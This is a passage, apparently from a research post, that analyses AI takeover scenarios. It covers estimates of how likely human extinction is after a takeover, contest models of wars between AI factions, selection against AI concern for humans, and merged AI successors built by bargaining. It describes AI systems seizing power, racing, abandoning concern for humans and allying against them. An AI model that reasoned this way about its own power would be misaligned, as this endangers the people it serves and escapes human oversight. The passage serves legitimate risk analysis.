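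Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of what one has, however rich one is. He finds this natural because people act this way all the time. His critics think it is a human quirk that training wouldn't necessarily produce in an AI, or that an AI might drop after reflecting on its goals. This is probably the most important disagreement about small preferences, and nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would weigh a galaxy against a planet of people.

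### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures of 25 percent for extinction and 50 percent for expected deaths come from a chain of guesses he published in 2025. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses matter.

The first guess is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or it might expect a reward from someone else, such as aliens it later meets who want humans kept alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilization that kept control of its AI systems could simulate an AI that wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and reward it if it treats them kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people.

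Greenblatt next puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at 20 percent. The AI may be impatient, or it may be racing against other AI systems. It may also simply never get around to saving people. He notes that human organizations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work. The chance that the AI has a small motive and the motive is enough is then

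0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70 percent.

He also allows a 30 percent chance that the AI is willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep humans alive. A motive that strong would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to about 72 percent. Some AI systems may also not want to expand quickly. After allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, including his 15 percent for extinction.

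His figure of about 30 percent expected deaths from industry is made up of 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from cases where a large share of people die but some survive, and another 7 from milder cases. These numbers imply that about 70 percent of people die in the second kind of case and about 9 percent in the third.

Active hostility contributes less to the risk. Greenblatt guesses an 8 percent chance that an AI kills many people because it wants to, and a 4 percent chance that it kills everyone for that reason. He counts some changes to people as death, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. Training could give an AI strange preferences about humans because so much of its training data is about them, but he expects most AI systems to drop such specific preferences on reflection.

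The last part of Greenblatt's estimate is killing that helps the AI win or keep power. He attributes 25 percent of deaths and a 5 percent chance of extinction to it in worlds where industry hasn't already killed everyone. He was moderately persuaded to expect fewer deaths because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Mass killing can also provoke a stronger response, and an AI may need human allies for a while. Several readers objected that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, while an AI would have no use for any. Another thought an AI might start a nuclear war to make its takeover easier. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

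A tiny concern for people does little to prevent these deaths, because by sparing people the AI would risk losing power, not just time. Suppose that killing everyone would raise its chance of keeping power from 99 percent to 99.1 percent. By sparing them, it would give up about a thousandth of everything it hopes for, which is a million times more than a billionth. The AI would lose little by sparing humans only if almost nothing still threatened its power.

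If the three causes of extinction don't overlap, they add up to about 23 percent (15, plus 4, plus 5 percent of the remaining 85), close to Greenblatt's 25 percent.

### Lower and higher guesses

This result depends more on the 85 percent chance of any motive than on the 15 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. If the chance that a small motive isn't enough doubled to 30 percent, the chance that humans have effective protection from industry would fall from 72 to about 60 percent. If the chance of any motive fell to 12 percent, the chance of protection would fall to about 10 percent.

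One reader on Redwood Research's site makes almost exactly this second change. He puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. About 1 percentage point comes from AI systems that care about humans themselves, another 1 from trade with humans elsewhere who solved alignment, and 5 to 10 from trade with aliens. He thinks real concern for humans would take so much success at alignment that the AI probably wouldn't have taken over, but Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training could produce a little such concern by accident.

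Another reader doubts that trade has more than a 50 percent chance of saving people from something like death, and says he would go below 1 percent if he were not uncertain about his own reasoning. He gives niceness at most about a 25 percent chance. He worries that some buyers might want a free human civilization with its own star system, but others might prefer frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo. These doubts about trade matter a lot for Greenblatt's estimate, because Greenblatt attributes about 60 percent of his hope to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own concern.

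Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic. In the discussion under the notes, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, at 35 percent. His earlier estimate was 25 percent for killing a large share. He now puts the chance of something like extinction at 25 percent. If that also refers to industrial growth alone, the total chance of extinction rises to nearly a third. He gives a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and a 75 percent chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to, as long as it takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

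If the two motives were independent, at least one would be present about 84 percent of the time, close to the original 85 percent. But Greenblatt agrees that they are linked. If concern for weaker beings is rarer than he thinks, fewer AI systems will have it and fewer outsiders will trade for it. The combined chance should be lower than 84 percent, even before we allow for his conditions on trade.

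Some estimates are somewhat lower. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies if it does. The commenter later settled on a 40 percent chance that more than half of humanity dies and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent does, which puts extinction below Greenblatt's 25 percent. These figures also depend on hopes for trade and on AI systems being slightly cooperative. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 percent.

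These people read and answer each other, so the similarity of several of their estimates, which are near 50 percent, is not much evidence that 50 percent is right. One reader suggested that we may not know enough to give a probability. Greenblatt says most people should do the same things about AI whether extinction after a takeover is 10 percent or 90 percent likely.

The chance that a single AI with no rivals would kill everyone matters for comparing war with coordination. If that chance is 95 percent, war can add at most five percentage points, and almost any leverage humans gain from rivalry would be worth the added risk. If it is 25 percent, people have much more to lose from anything that increases what an AI must give up to spare them.

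## Does war make an AI abandon whatever concern for humans it has?

Christiano calls war the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover because a delay hurts a single faction far more than it hurts AI systems as a whole. If they all start expanding into space a few days late, they lose almost none of the space they could reach. But a faction that falls a few days behind a rival may lose a large part of that space to the rival.

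A faction in such a race could kill people without meaning them any harm, by ruining their habitat or taking the farmland and power plants they need to live. (Factions may also attack people on purpose, which is a separate danger.)

### What a delay costs in a race

A contest function turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. Let *x* be A's strength and *y* be B's, and suppose that A wins with probability

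*x* / (*x* + *y*).

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are at war, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. If they are equally strong, each has a 1/2 chance. Now suppose that strength doubles every 30 days, and that A loses a month because it builds in a way that keeps the Earth livable. B doesn't take this precaution, so it ends up twice as strong as A, and A's chance of winning falls to 1/3. If the winner takes everything, A loses a sixth of the prize on average. An AI without rivals would lose only about a billionth of the prize by waiting the same month, so having a rival makes the loss from sparing humans more than 150 million times as large.

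Even a one-day delay cuts A's chance of winning to 49.4 percent, an expected loss of about 0.6 percent of the prize. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of the prize for humans could wait about four hours, while one willing to give up only a billionth could wait about 15 thousandths of a second.

These numbers depend on how fast the factions grow and on how much an advantage in strength matters. We can vary the second by raising both strengths to a power *m*, so that A wins with probability *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ). A larger *m* makes the contest more decisive, so the same advantage in strength improves the odds more. The table shows how much of the prize A loses by waiting if the two sides start out equal.

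| Strength doubles every | One day, *m* = 1 | 30 days, *m* = 1 | One day, *m* = 3 | 30 days, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% |
| Year | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.14% | 4.3% |
| 10 years | 0.005% | 0.14% | 0.014% | 0.43% |

Slower growth greatly reduces what a faction loses by delaying, but not enough for a very small concern for humans to justify the delay. For a faction to lose only a billionth of the prize by waiting a month, with *m* = 1, strength would have to double about once every 14 million years. So Christiano's argument doesn't need explosive growth if the AI barely cares. If the AI cares more, the growth rate matters. A faction willing to give up half a percent of the prize could wait a month if strength doubled every ten years, but not if it doubled every year.

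A faction that waits also loses a larger share of its chance of winning when it has more rivals. With ten equal factions and *m* = 1, waiting a month while the others don't cuts a faction's chance by nearly half, from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

A more decisive contest is worse for people when the factions are closely matched but better for them when one is far ahead. Suppose A starts 100 times as strong as B. With *m* = 1, a month's delay lowers A's chance of winning from about 99 to 98 percent. With *m* = 3, the same delay lowers it by only about 0.0007 percentage points, because B has almost no chance either way.

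This pressure exists even if the factions never fight. In Fearon's bargaining model, the shares that both sides would accept depend on each side's chance of winning a war. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, two equal factions could settle on anything that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. After A's month of restraint, the range falls to about 0.23 to 0.43. A faction that expects to negotiate next year, or one in a long standoff, therefore has much the same reason to build quickly as one that expects to fight.

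### When restraint saves nobody

A's sacrifice may not protect people, as the example has so far assumed it would, because B's industry is on the same planet. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that if even some of the powerful AI systems want to industrialize quickly, they will, unless the systems coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

Let *v* be the value A places on human survival, *L* the value it loses by holding back, and *q* the amount by which its restraint raises humanity's chance of surviving. A holds back only when

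*qv* > *L*.

An AI in full control can make *q* close to 1, and *L* is tiny. Rivalry raises *L* and may also push *q* toward zero. If B's factories alone would make the Earth uninhabitable, A gains nothing by building more gently, however much it cares about people. A would do better to spend its effort stopping B.

Greenblatt's exception for industrial races applies when the AI systems can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial fraction of any one system's resources. Judging by the contest function, sparing people could easily take that large a share if the factions are evenly matched and growing fast.

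Greenblatt's 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough is an average over all takeovers, so the chance of failure during a race could be far higher. Suppose one takeover in ten involves such a race, and a small motive fails in 80 percent of those takeovers and 13 percent of the rest. The average would still be about 20 percent. Someone could therefore accept Greenblatt's estimate and still agree with Christiano that people would probably die in an AI war.

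### Caring, ceasing to care and losing

In the example, A cares about humans throughout the war, but the war keeps it from acting on that concern, so people might die anyway. If B surrendered, A would have every reason to protect the survivors.

A faction might also rewrite its goals or build successors with different ones. An AI that wants people to live has a reason to preserve that goal in itself and its successors, because an AI without it would let people die. But a faction at war may not have time to check what its successors want.

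Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In his story, the systems least constrained by their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest from what was intended. War could add to this drift. Suppose each redesign has a 1 percent chance of removing a faction's concern for humans, unless the faction spends an hour checking to prevent it. After 100 unchecked redesigns, the chance that the concern survives is 37 percent. Checking them all would take 100 hours, and if strength doubles every 30 days, an evenly matched faction would lose about 2.4 percent of the prize through the delay. A faction that valued human survival at a thousandth of the prize would therefore skip the checks.

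This may overstate the danger. A faction also has to make sure that its successors keep the goals it cares about most, and the same checks might cover its concern for humans with little extra work. But the checks would have to be good. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, which leaves people with less control. A faction could lose control of its own successors in the same way. If it can't read the goals of the design that fights best, it may have to choose between that design and a weaker one whose goals it can check.

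A faction might even drop its concern for humans deliberately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has asked whether good values can survive long competition, notes that values that require protecting frail biological humans may have a unique vulnerability. A rival could threaten people to extract concessions from anyone who cares about them. An AI that no longer cared would be harder to blackmail, although it might get most of this benefit by convincingly pretending not to care.

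Selection works differently, because no faction has to change its goals. Factions that care about people lose more often, leaving those that never cared. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three without anything like sex or death, since developers and AI systems copy designs that work.

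Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His example is a male lion that kills cubs fathered by other males so that their mother will mate with him sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long among lions. Among AI systems, he expects one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks it, because it has more options. By the same reasoning, a faction that can use any land has more options than one that has to leave room for people.

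The strength of this effect would depend on the number of contests and on how much caring about humans slows a faction down. Suppose eight factions fight a knockout tournament, and each has an even chance of caring about humans. Factions of the same kind are evenly matched, but caring delays a faction by a month before each round, so it beats an indifferent one only a third of the time. After three rounds, the chance that the winner cares about humans has fallen from 50 to 26 percent. With 1,024 factions and ten rounds, it falls to about 2 percent. But if caring delays a faction by only a day per round, the winner of the eight-faction tournament still has a 49 percent chance of caring.

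Selection against concern for humans seems like a minor worry in a single war between a few AI systems. It matters more in a long struggle among many factions that keep splitting and copying themselves. In a short war, people are in more danger from factions that still care about them but can't act on that concern without risking defeat.

### Who does the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions are minimal, and dog and cattle breeding meets them too. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favor docile ones. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, competition might likewise produce obedient systems instead of power-hungry ones.

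They use aviation as an example. Airlines have competed fiercely for decades while flying has become much safer, partly because passengers want safe flights and regulators and courts punish companies that neglect safety. Competition favors whatever the environment rewards, which in this case was safety.

In an AI war, the factions' survival would depend on beating each other, and people would have no say in which systems got copied. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. They mention an imagined walled park where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them, and the winners get to reproduce. An AI war between many factions could look a lot like that, but with no wall to contain the fighting.

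The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a paper that Boudry discusses in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry thinks we are further from ecosystem scenarios than they suggest. His view is relevant to how likely an uncontrolled AI war is, but it offers little reassurance about what would happen in one.

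Boudry and Friederich make another argument that does apply during a war. Intelligent AI systems could plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance, and digital copying can be far more accurate than biological reproduction, so a faction wouldn't have to lose its concern for humans through random errors. But planning doesn't make A any stronger relative to B. A faction that can foresee and prevent accidental changes to its values can also foresee how much ground it will lose by acting on them.

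### Goals that can wait

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems with competition. In an arms race, every side may end up worse off than if they had all held back, so they all have a reason to coordinate. In other contests, some values are at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests that good values needn't have any such disadvantage. An AI that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can use the same strategy as one that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both seize resources as fast as they can and differ only in what they build at the end.

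This works well for goals that can wait. A space probe could carry instructions to create happy lives once the race for distant galaxies is over, and those instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After the fastest probes had traveled ten billion light-years, the probe with the instructions would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

An AI can't postpone concern for people who are already alive in the same way. If it only wanted the future to contain happy people, it could ignore us during the war and create new people afterward. But if it wants the eight billion people alive now to survive, it has to protect them during the war, when delay is most dangerous to it. So war threatens this concern far more than it threatens most of the AI's other goals.

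A patient faction could still fight as ruthlessly as its rivals and return to protecting people after it won. This would help us only if the faction won with its concern intact and people were still alive. Suppose faction A cares about humans, while faction B would let them all die if it won. If A races at full speed, it wins half the time and people have, say, a 50 percent chance of surviving the war, so they have a 25 percent chance of ending up alive under A. If holding back for a month raises their chance of surviving the war to 60 percent but reduces A's chance of winning to a third, their overall chance falls to 20 percent.

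In this example, even an AI that cared about nothing except human survival would race. Holding back would be better for people only if it made them more than one and a half times as likely to survive the war. A faction's ruthlessness toward people during a war is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped caring about them.

Scanning people's brains before the war could make it easier for a faction to postpone acting on its concern for them, since it could store the scans and run them later. This requires time to scan everyone, storage that survives the fighting, and the assumption that a person survives if their scan is run later.

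### Could the factions all slow down?

If A and B both wait a month, they stay equally strong, and each still has a one in two chance of winning. They lose only what an AI without rivals would lose by waiting. They don't have to make peace to do this, because they could limit industry on Earth and keep fighting elsewhere. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination could prevent many races that every side dislikes, and Hendrycks writes that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection.

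Such a pause would need good inspections. If B secretly kept building for a week before A noticed, B's chance of winning would rise to 54 percent, and A might never catch up. Every faction strong enough to threaten the others would also have to join, because a single holdout would leave the rest with the original problem.

Some factions may not want to slow down at all. Carlsmith worries about value systems he compares to locusts, which value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would agree to waste less on a race because it would get more paperclips, but a locust wants the race itself. The only ways to stop a locust are to outgrow it, defeat it or prevent it from arising, and Carlsmith is also frightened by how much control this might require. A merely indifferent faction is easier to deal with because it loses almost nothing from a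 shared month of delay, though it may still demand something in return for agreeing.

### Short wars and shelters

Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree because they differ on how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one system can quickly become far stronger than the rest, the fight will be short and the winner will have had little reason to wreck the Earth to win.

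A war of a few weeks could be over long before waste heat from the factions' industry killed anyone, but a race that lasted a year would probably produce deadly heat unless they moved most of their industry off the planet. As a rough calculation, suppose the industry's energy use on Earth starts at about 20 terawatts, as much as humanity uses now, and doubles every 30 days. After three months, its waste heat would still be small compared with the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. After nine months, it would give off about 10,000 terawatts, roughly 8 percent of what the Earth absorbs, and would heat the planet about five times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide.

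Two closely matched factions might spend a year racing to build up before a war that lasts an afternoon, and the damage from the race would be much the same as in a long war. So Soares's reply works only if one side gains an early lead large enough to make the race pointless. Even then, people would depend on the victor, and Soares doesn't expect the victor to care about them.

Shelters could protect people in a longer race, and a faction at war could build them without stopping everything else. Suppose it devotes 1 percent of its industry to shelters for a month and keeps growing with the rest. If strength doubles every 30 days and *m* = 1, an evenly matched faction would lose about 0.17 percent of the prize, roughly a hundredth of what it would lose by stopping for the month. An AI willing to give up half a percent of the prize for humans could accept that loss, but one willing to give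 up only a billionth would not.

The shelters also have to survive the war. If the other side attacks them or tries to seize them for their power and materials, the faction has to defend them, which could take far more resources than building them. If several factions care slightly about people, each may prefer to let another build the shelters, and they may not get built in time.

If a faction waits for its industry to double ten more times, the share of that industry needed to build the same shelters would fall to about a thousandth of what it is now, and building them would lose the faction only about two millionths of the prize. But ten doublings take 300 days, and by then the heat from that industry could have made much of the Earth uninhabitable. A faction that cares only slightly about humans would therefore have to start building before the sacrifice became small enough for it to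 accept.

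## Does a slight concern for humans survive a deal among AI systems?

A settlement would end the race between AI factions that makes sparing people so dangerous for the factions. But a faction that cares about humans would then have to make decisions jointly with others that may not care at all. If nine factions are indifferent to humans and a tenth cares, whether the nine overrule the tenth depends on how the factions combine their goals.

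### Building a joint successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies. The companies can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, but then they have to keep paying to make sure managers serve the owners. Dai thinks merging would be much more attractive to AIs. They could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions (measures of how much each AI wants each outcome) and give it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it, which seems easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs may end up merging into one.

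If the members have utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, the successor maximizes

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where the weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. This is a compromise utility function. It doesn't work like a vote, because a member that is indifferent to humans contributes zero whether they live or die. Nine indifferent members object to sparing people only because of the resources it takes.

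Merging could also remove a possible protection for people. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. The humans would be safe if the machines kept peace with them under the same laws the machines used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that merged AIs would not need laws among themselves. People would then depend entirely on what the merged successor wanted.

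The reason for adding the utilities, rather than combining them another way, comes from a theorem in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was writing about what is good for a society, but his theorem also applies to a joint successor. It assumes that the members and the successor all judge gambles by their expected utility, and that the successor agrees with its members whenever they all think one option is at least as good as another.

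*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. We can adapt it to two AIs, one that wants a galaxy of paperclips and one that wants a galaxy of staples. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their galaxy or neither does. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets one. Each AI has a 50 percent chance in both gambles, so neither AI prefers one gamble to the other, and the successor can't either. If the successor assigns a value of 0 to the outcome in which neither gets a galaxy, then half the value of satisfying both AIs must equal half the value of satisfying the first alone plus half the value of satisfying the second alone. The successor must therefore value satisfying both at the sum of the values it assigns to satisfying each alone.

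AI factions care only whether a deal gets them more of what they want, so it hardly matters to them whether the numbers in the theorem measure anyone's well-being. Philosophers often object that the numbers may not, which is a serious problem for a theory of ethics.

### Who gets how much weight

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a successor could ignore one party and still be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would help one party without hurting another. A faction wouldn't sign a deal that ignored it if it could do better by fighting, so the weights have to reflect what each side could get on its own.

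The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among the deals that both sides prefer to no deal. We take each side's gain over what it would get if talks failed, multiply the gains, and pick the deal with the largest product. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, A expects 0.5 of the prize from war and B expects 0.3. If A gets the share *x*, the product is

(*x* − 0.5) × (1 − *x* − 0.3),

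which is largest when *x* is 0.6. If we scale each AI's utility so that its share of the deal counts as 1, this corresponds to weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Nash's rule also doesn't depend on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. An AI that multiplied all its utilities by a thousand would dominate a plain sum but gain nothing under Nash's rule. The weights may still not determine the split. If both AIs simply want as many resources as possible, a successor with these weights would be just as satisfied giving all the resources to A as dividing them. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that only one split is best.

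Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* also says each side's share would be close to its chance of winning a fight, however unfair that seems. Humans would therefore get almost no weight of their own.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the same kind of joint successor and adds that AIs have no reason to let humans sign the treaty, because every extra party would want a share of the universe. But the argument assumes that none of the AIs cares about humans for their own sake. If one of them does, humans can benefit from the treaty without signing it.

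### When one member's concern is enough

Suppose that sparing humans takes a share *c* of the bloc's resources. If utility grows in proportion to resources, this lowers every member's utility by *c*, and so it lowers the weighted sum by *c* too. Suppose also that one member has weight *w* and values human survival at *v*, measured as a fraction of what it gets from the deal. The successor spares humans when

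*wv* > *c*.

If several members care, we add up their values of *wv*. If a bloc has ten equal members and only one cares, valuing human survival at a millionth of its utility, the sum is 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the bloc's resources, or 10⁻⁹, the sum is a hundred times that share, so the successor spares them. With equal weights, one such member would be enough in a bloc of up to 999 members.

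The factions don't have to merge for this to work. If they divided the universe instead, the one that cares about humans could give up all the resources needed to spare them. That would take a billionth of the total, which is a hundred-millionth of its own tenth, and it would be willing to give up a millionth. The other nine would only have to accept those resources and leave people alone.

A deal can weaken an AI's concern for humans if that concern scales with what the AI owns, but not if it is fixed. Suppose the bloc can reach a billion galaxies and sparing humans takes the equivalent of one. An AI willing to give up five billionths of whatever it owns would give up as many as five galaxies if it owned them all. If a deal left it with a tenth of them, it would give up at most half a galaxy, which is too little. An AI that values human survival at five galaxies, however many it owns, would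 give up the one galaxy needed in either case.

### A pact or a single victor

If the factions fight until one wins, that faction's attitude to humans is the only one that counts. Suppose each of five AI systems independently has a 30 percent chance of caring enough to spare people. If the victor is random, it cares with probability 30 percent. If all five make a pact, the chance that at least one member cares is

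1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

So if sparing humans takes a small enough share of the bloc's resources that one member's concern is enough, the pact gives people an 83 percent chance of being spared. The comparison overstates people's chances in a war, because factions that hold back for people's sake lose more often and people also have to survive the fighting. If people survived it half the time, their chance of ending up alive under a victor that cared would be only 15 percent.

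But a pact is also more likely to include a system that wants to hurt people. If each system independently has a 5 percent chance of wanting this, so does a victor chosen at random, while a pact of five has about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one such system.

An AI could acquire such a wish in several ways. Clifton notes that evolution can favor aggression toward outsiders, and that training might do the same. Humans would be outsiders to a pact among AI systems. An AI that learns its values from human behavior could also pick up more hostility than those humans would endorse on reflection.

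One way to combine the two risks is to assume that each system has a 30 percent chance of caring about humans, a 5 percent chance of wanting to harm them and a 65 percent chance of being indifferent.

| Attitudes among those in power | One random victor | Pact of five |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cares, none wants harm | 30% | 66% |
| Some care and some want harm | 0% | 17% |
| At least one wants harm, none cares | 5% | 5% |
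| All are indifferent | 65% | 12% |

The pact is no more likely than the victor to contain unopposed malice. It mostly replaces indifference with concern, but it also adds a 17 percent chance of a bloc whose members disagree about people.

The pact also loses its advantage if sparing people takes more resources, because a merged bloc averages its members' concern for people, while a victor acts only on its own. Suppose a system that cares values human survival at a millionth of its utility, and sparing people takes half a millionth of the available resources. A victor that cared would still spare them, but a bloc of five equal members would do so only if at least three cared, and the chance of that is only about 16 percent. War would then offer people better odds, unless the fighting itself killed everyone about half the time. The case for the pact therefore requires that sparing people take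 few resources and that several systems each have an independent chance of caring about them.

All of this assumes that every faction can join. Dai suspects that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works could not merge with one that doesn't. The pact might therefore leave out the systems that people can still influence most. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition because of what they share with humanity, and the others to form a rival coalition in response. If so, the members of each coalition will have similar attitudes to people, and the chance that a coalition includes one that cares about them may be much lower than 83 percent.

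### Systems with the same upbringing

The systems may have similar attitudes toward humans even if they don't choose their partners. Developers train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so training probably leaves a little kindness in all of the systems or in none of them.

Suppose each of the five systems still has a 30 percent chance of caring about people, but there is a 50 percent chance that all five share one attitude. Otherwise, their attitudes are independent. The chance that the pact includes at least one system that cares is then about 57 percent, down from 83 percent when their attitudes are always independent. If the chance of a shared attitude is 80 percent, the chance that the pact includes one that cares falls to 41 percent. If they always share an attitude, it is 30 percent, the same as the chance that a random victor cares.

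The weakest part of the argument for a pact may be its assumption that each of the five systems has a separate chance of caring about humans. When people put that chance at 30 percent for an AI, most of their uncertainty seems to be about how training works in general. Soares and Christiano, for example, disagree about whether a slight concern could survive failed alignment at all. The answer would apply to all five systems at once, so the assumption makes the pact look safer than it is.

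Similarity among the members would help in two ways. If they all cared about humans, merging wouldn't dilute their concern. A pact would also be less likely to include a single malicious system among otherwise kind ones. In the example with a 50 percent chance of a shared attitude, the chance that the pact contains a member that wants to hurt people falls from 23 percent to about 14 percent.

### When members want opposite things

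Suppose one member values human survival at a millionth of its utility and another values human extinction just as much. If they have equal weight, their preferences cancel. The successor is then as indifferent to human survival as one whose members never cared, and it would let everyone die if keeping them alive reduced its utility by even a billionth.

If one preference is stronger than the other, a trade may be possible. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a case where two sets of values conflict on one matter and agree on another. The side that cares more about the second matter concedes something on the first. Similarly, an AI that only slightly wants people dead might let them live in exchange for a few more galaxies. If the AIs merge, their successor makes such trades automatically, because it adds up everything its members want.

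The successor may also find compromises that are terrible for people. Suppose one member of the bloc cares about people and the other wants to harm them, and human extinction is worth 0 to both. People living well is worth 3 to the first member and 0 to the second. People living with some of them mistreated by the bloc is worth 2 to each. The total is then 4 for mistreatment and 3 for a good life, so the successor keeps people alive and mistreats some of them. If the member that cares had ruled alone, it would have let people live well. Anyone who thinks some lives are worse than death may therefore worry more about the pact's 17 percent chance of mixed attitudes than about its 12 percent chance of indifference.

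### Weights that change after the deal

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that fixed weights no longer suffice when the members have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this even though neither cares about the color.

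Critch and Russell prove that any Pareto-optimal plan must work somewhat like this bet. The successor multiplies each member's original weight by the probability that member gave to what the successor later observes. Members that predicted better therefore gain influence over everything the successor does, at the expense of those that predicted worse.

An AI could lose its ability to protect people this way. Suppose the one member in ten that cares about humans gives a 0.1 percent chance to some discovery, while the others give it 99.9 percent. If the successor makes the discovery, that member's weight falls from a tenth to about one nine-thousandth. Its concern for humans is a millionth of its utility, so that concern now counts for about 10⁻¹⁰ in the sum, a ninth of what would justify a sacrifice of one billionth. If the successor doesn't make the discovery, the member's weight rises to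 about 99 percent. The member could ask to exempt human survival from the bet, but it expects to win, so by its own beliefs the exemption would make the deal worse.

The loss of weight is dangerous mainly if the discovery comes before the successor decides how fast to build. Once the bloc has spread to other stars, even the reduced weight is enough to keep people alive.

### Losing the small print

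A concern worth a millionth of one member's utility is easy to leave out of a treaty. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to merge, and compares reading an AI's source code to looking at a person's MRI scan. If so, the factions would have to estimate each other's goals, and an estimate accurate to one part in ten thousand could miss the concern for humans entirely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which is about cooperation among distant civilizations that can't talk to each other, starts from an ideal compromise utility function that reflects everyone's values, then turns to simpler rules of thumb for practical use. AI factions could talk to each other, but they might simplify for similar reasons.

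The member that cares would have a reason to object, since it knows what it wants even if the others can't see it. How long it would hold out depends on what else is at stake. If nothing threatens the factions, it would lose much less than a millionth of what it wants even if the talks ran for an extra century. But if an equally strong faction outside the talks were doubling its strength every 30 days, as in the earlier example of a race, the member would drop its demand rather than delay the deal by more than about 15 seconds. It would also drop the demand if insisting raised the chance of war by more than one in 100,000, assuming it would lose a tenth of what it wants in a war.

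A slight concern for humans is more likely to survive a calm negotiation than a hurried truce. Factions that have just stepped back from war might agree on territory and weapons first, and their industry could already have harmed people by the time they agreed on how to treat humans.

Long competition could also erode a slight concern for humans. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only paperclips. While its programmers can still turn it off, it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because the programmers wouldn't believe a promise. Much later it meets thousands of equally powerful AIs, and all of them keep adjusting their goals to win trust and bargain better. Eventually they want almost the same thing, and only a small percentage of the original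 AI's goal still concerns paperclips. If competition can do that to an AI's main goal, a concern that starts at a millionth has little chance of surviving. Miller and colleagues expect smaller changes in an AI that faces only a few peers, which seems closer to a pact of five.

### Bluffing about humans

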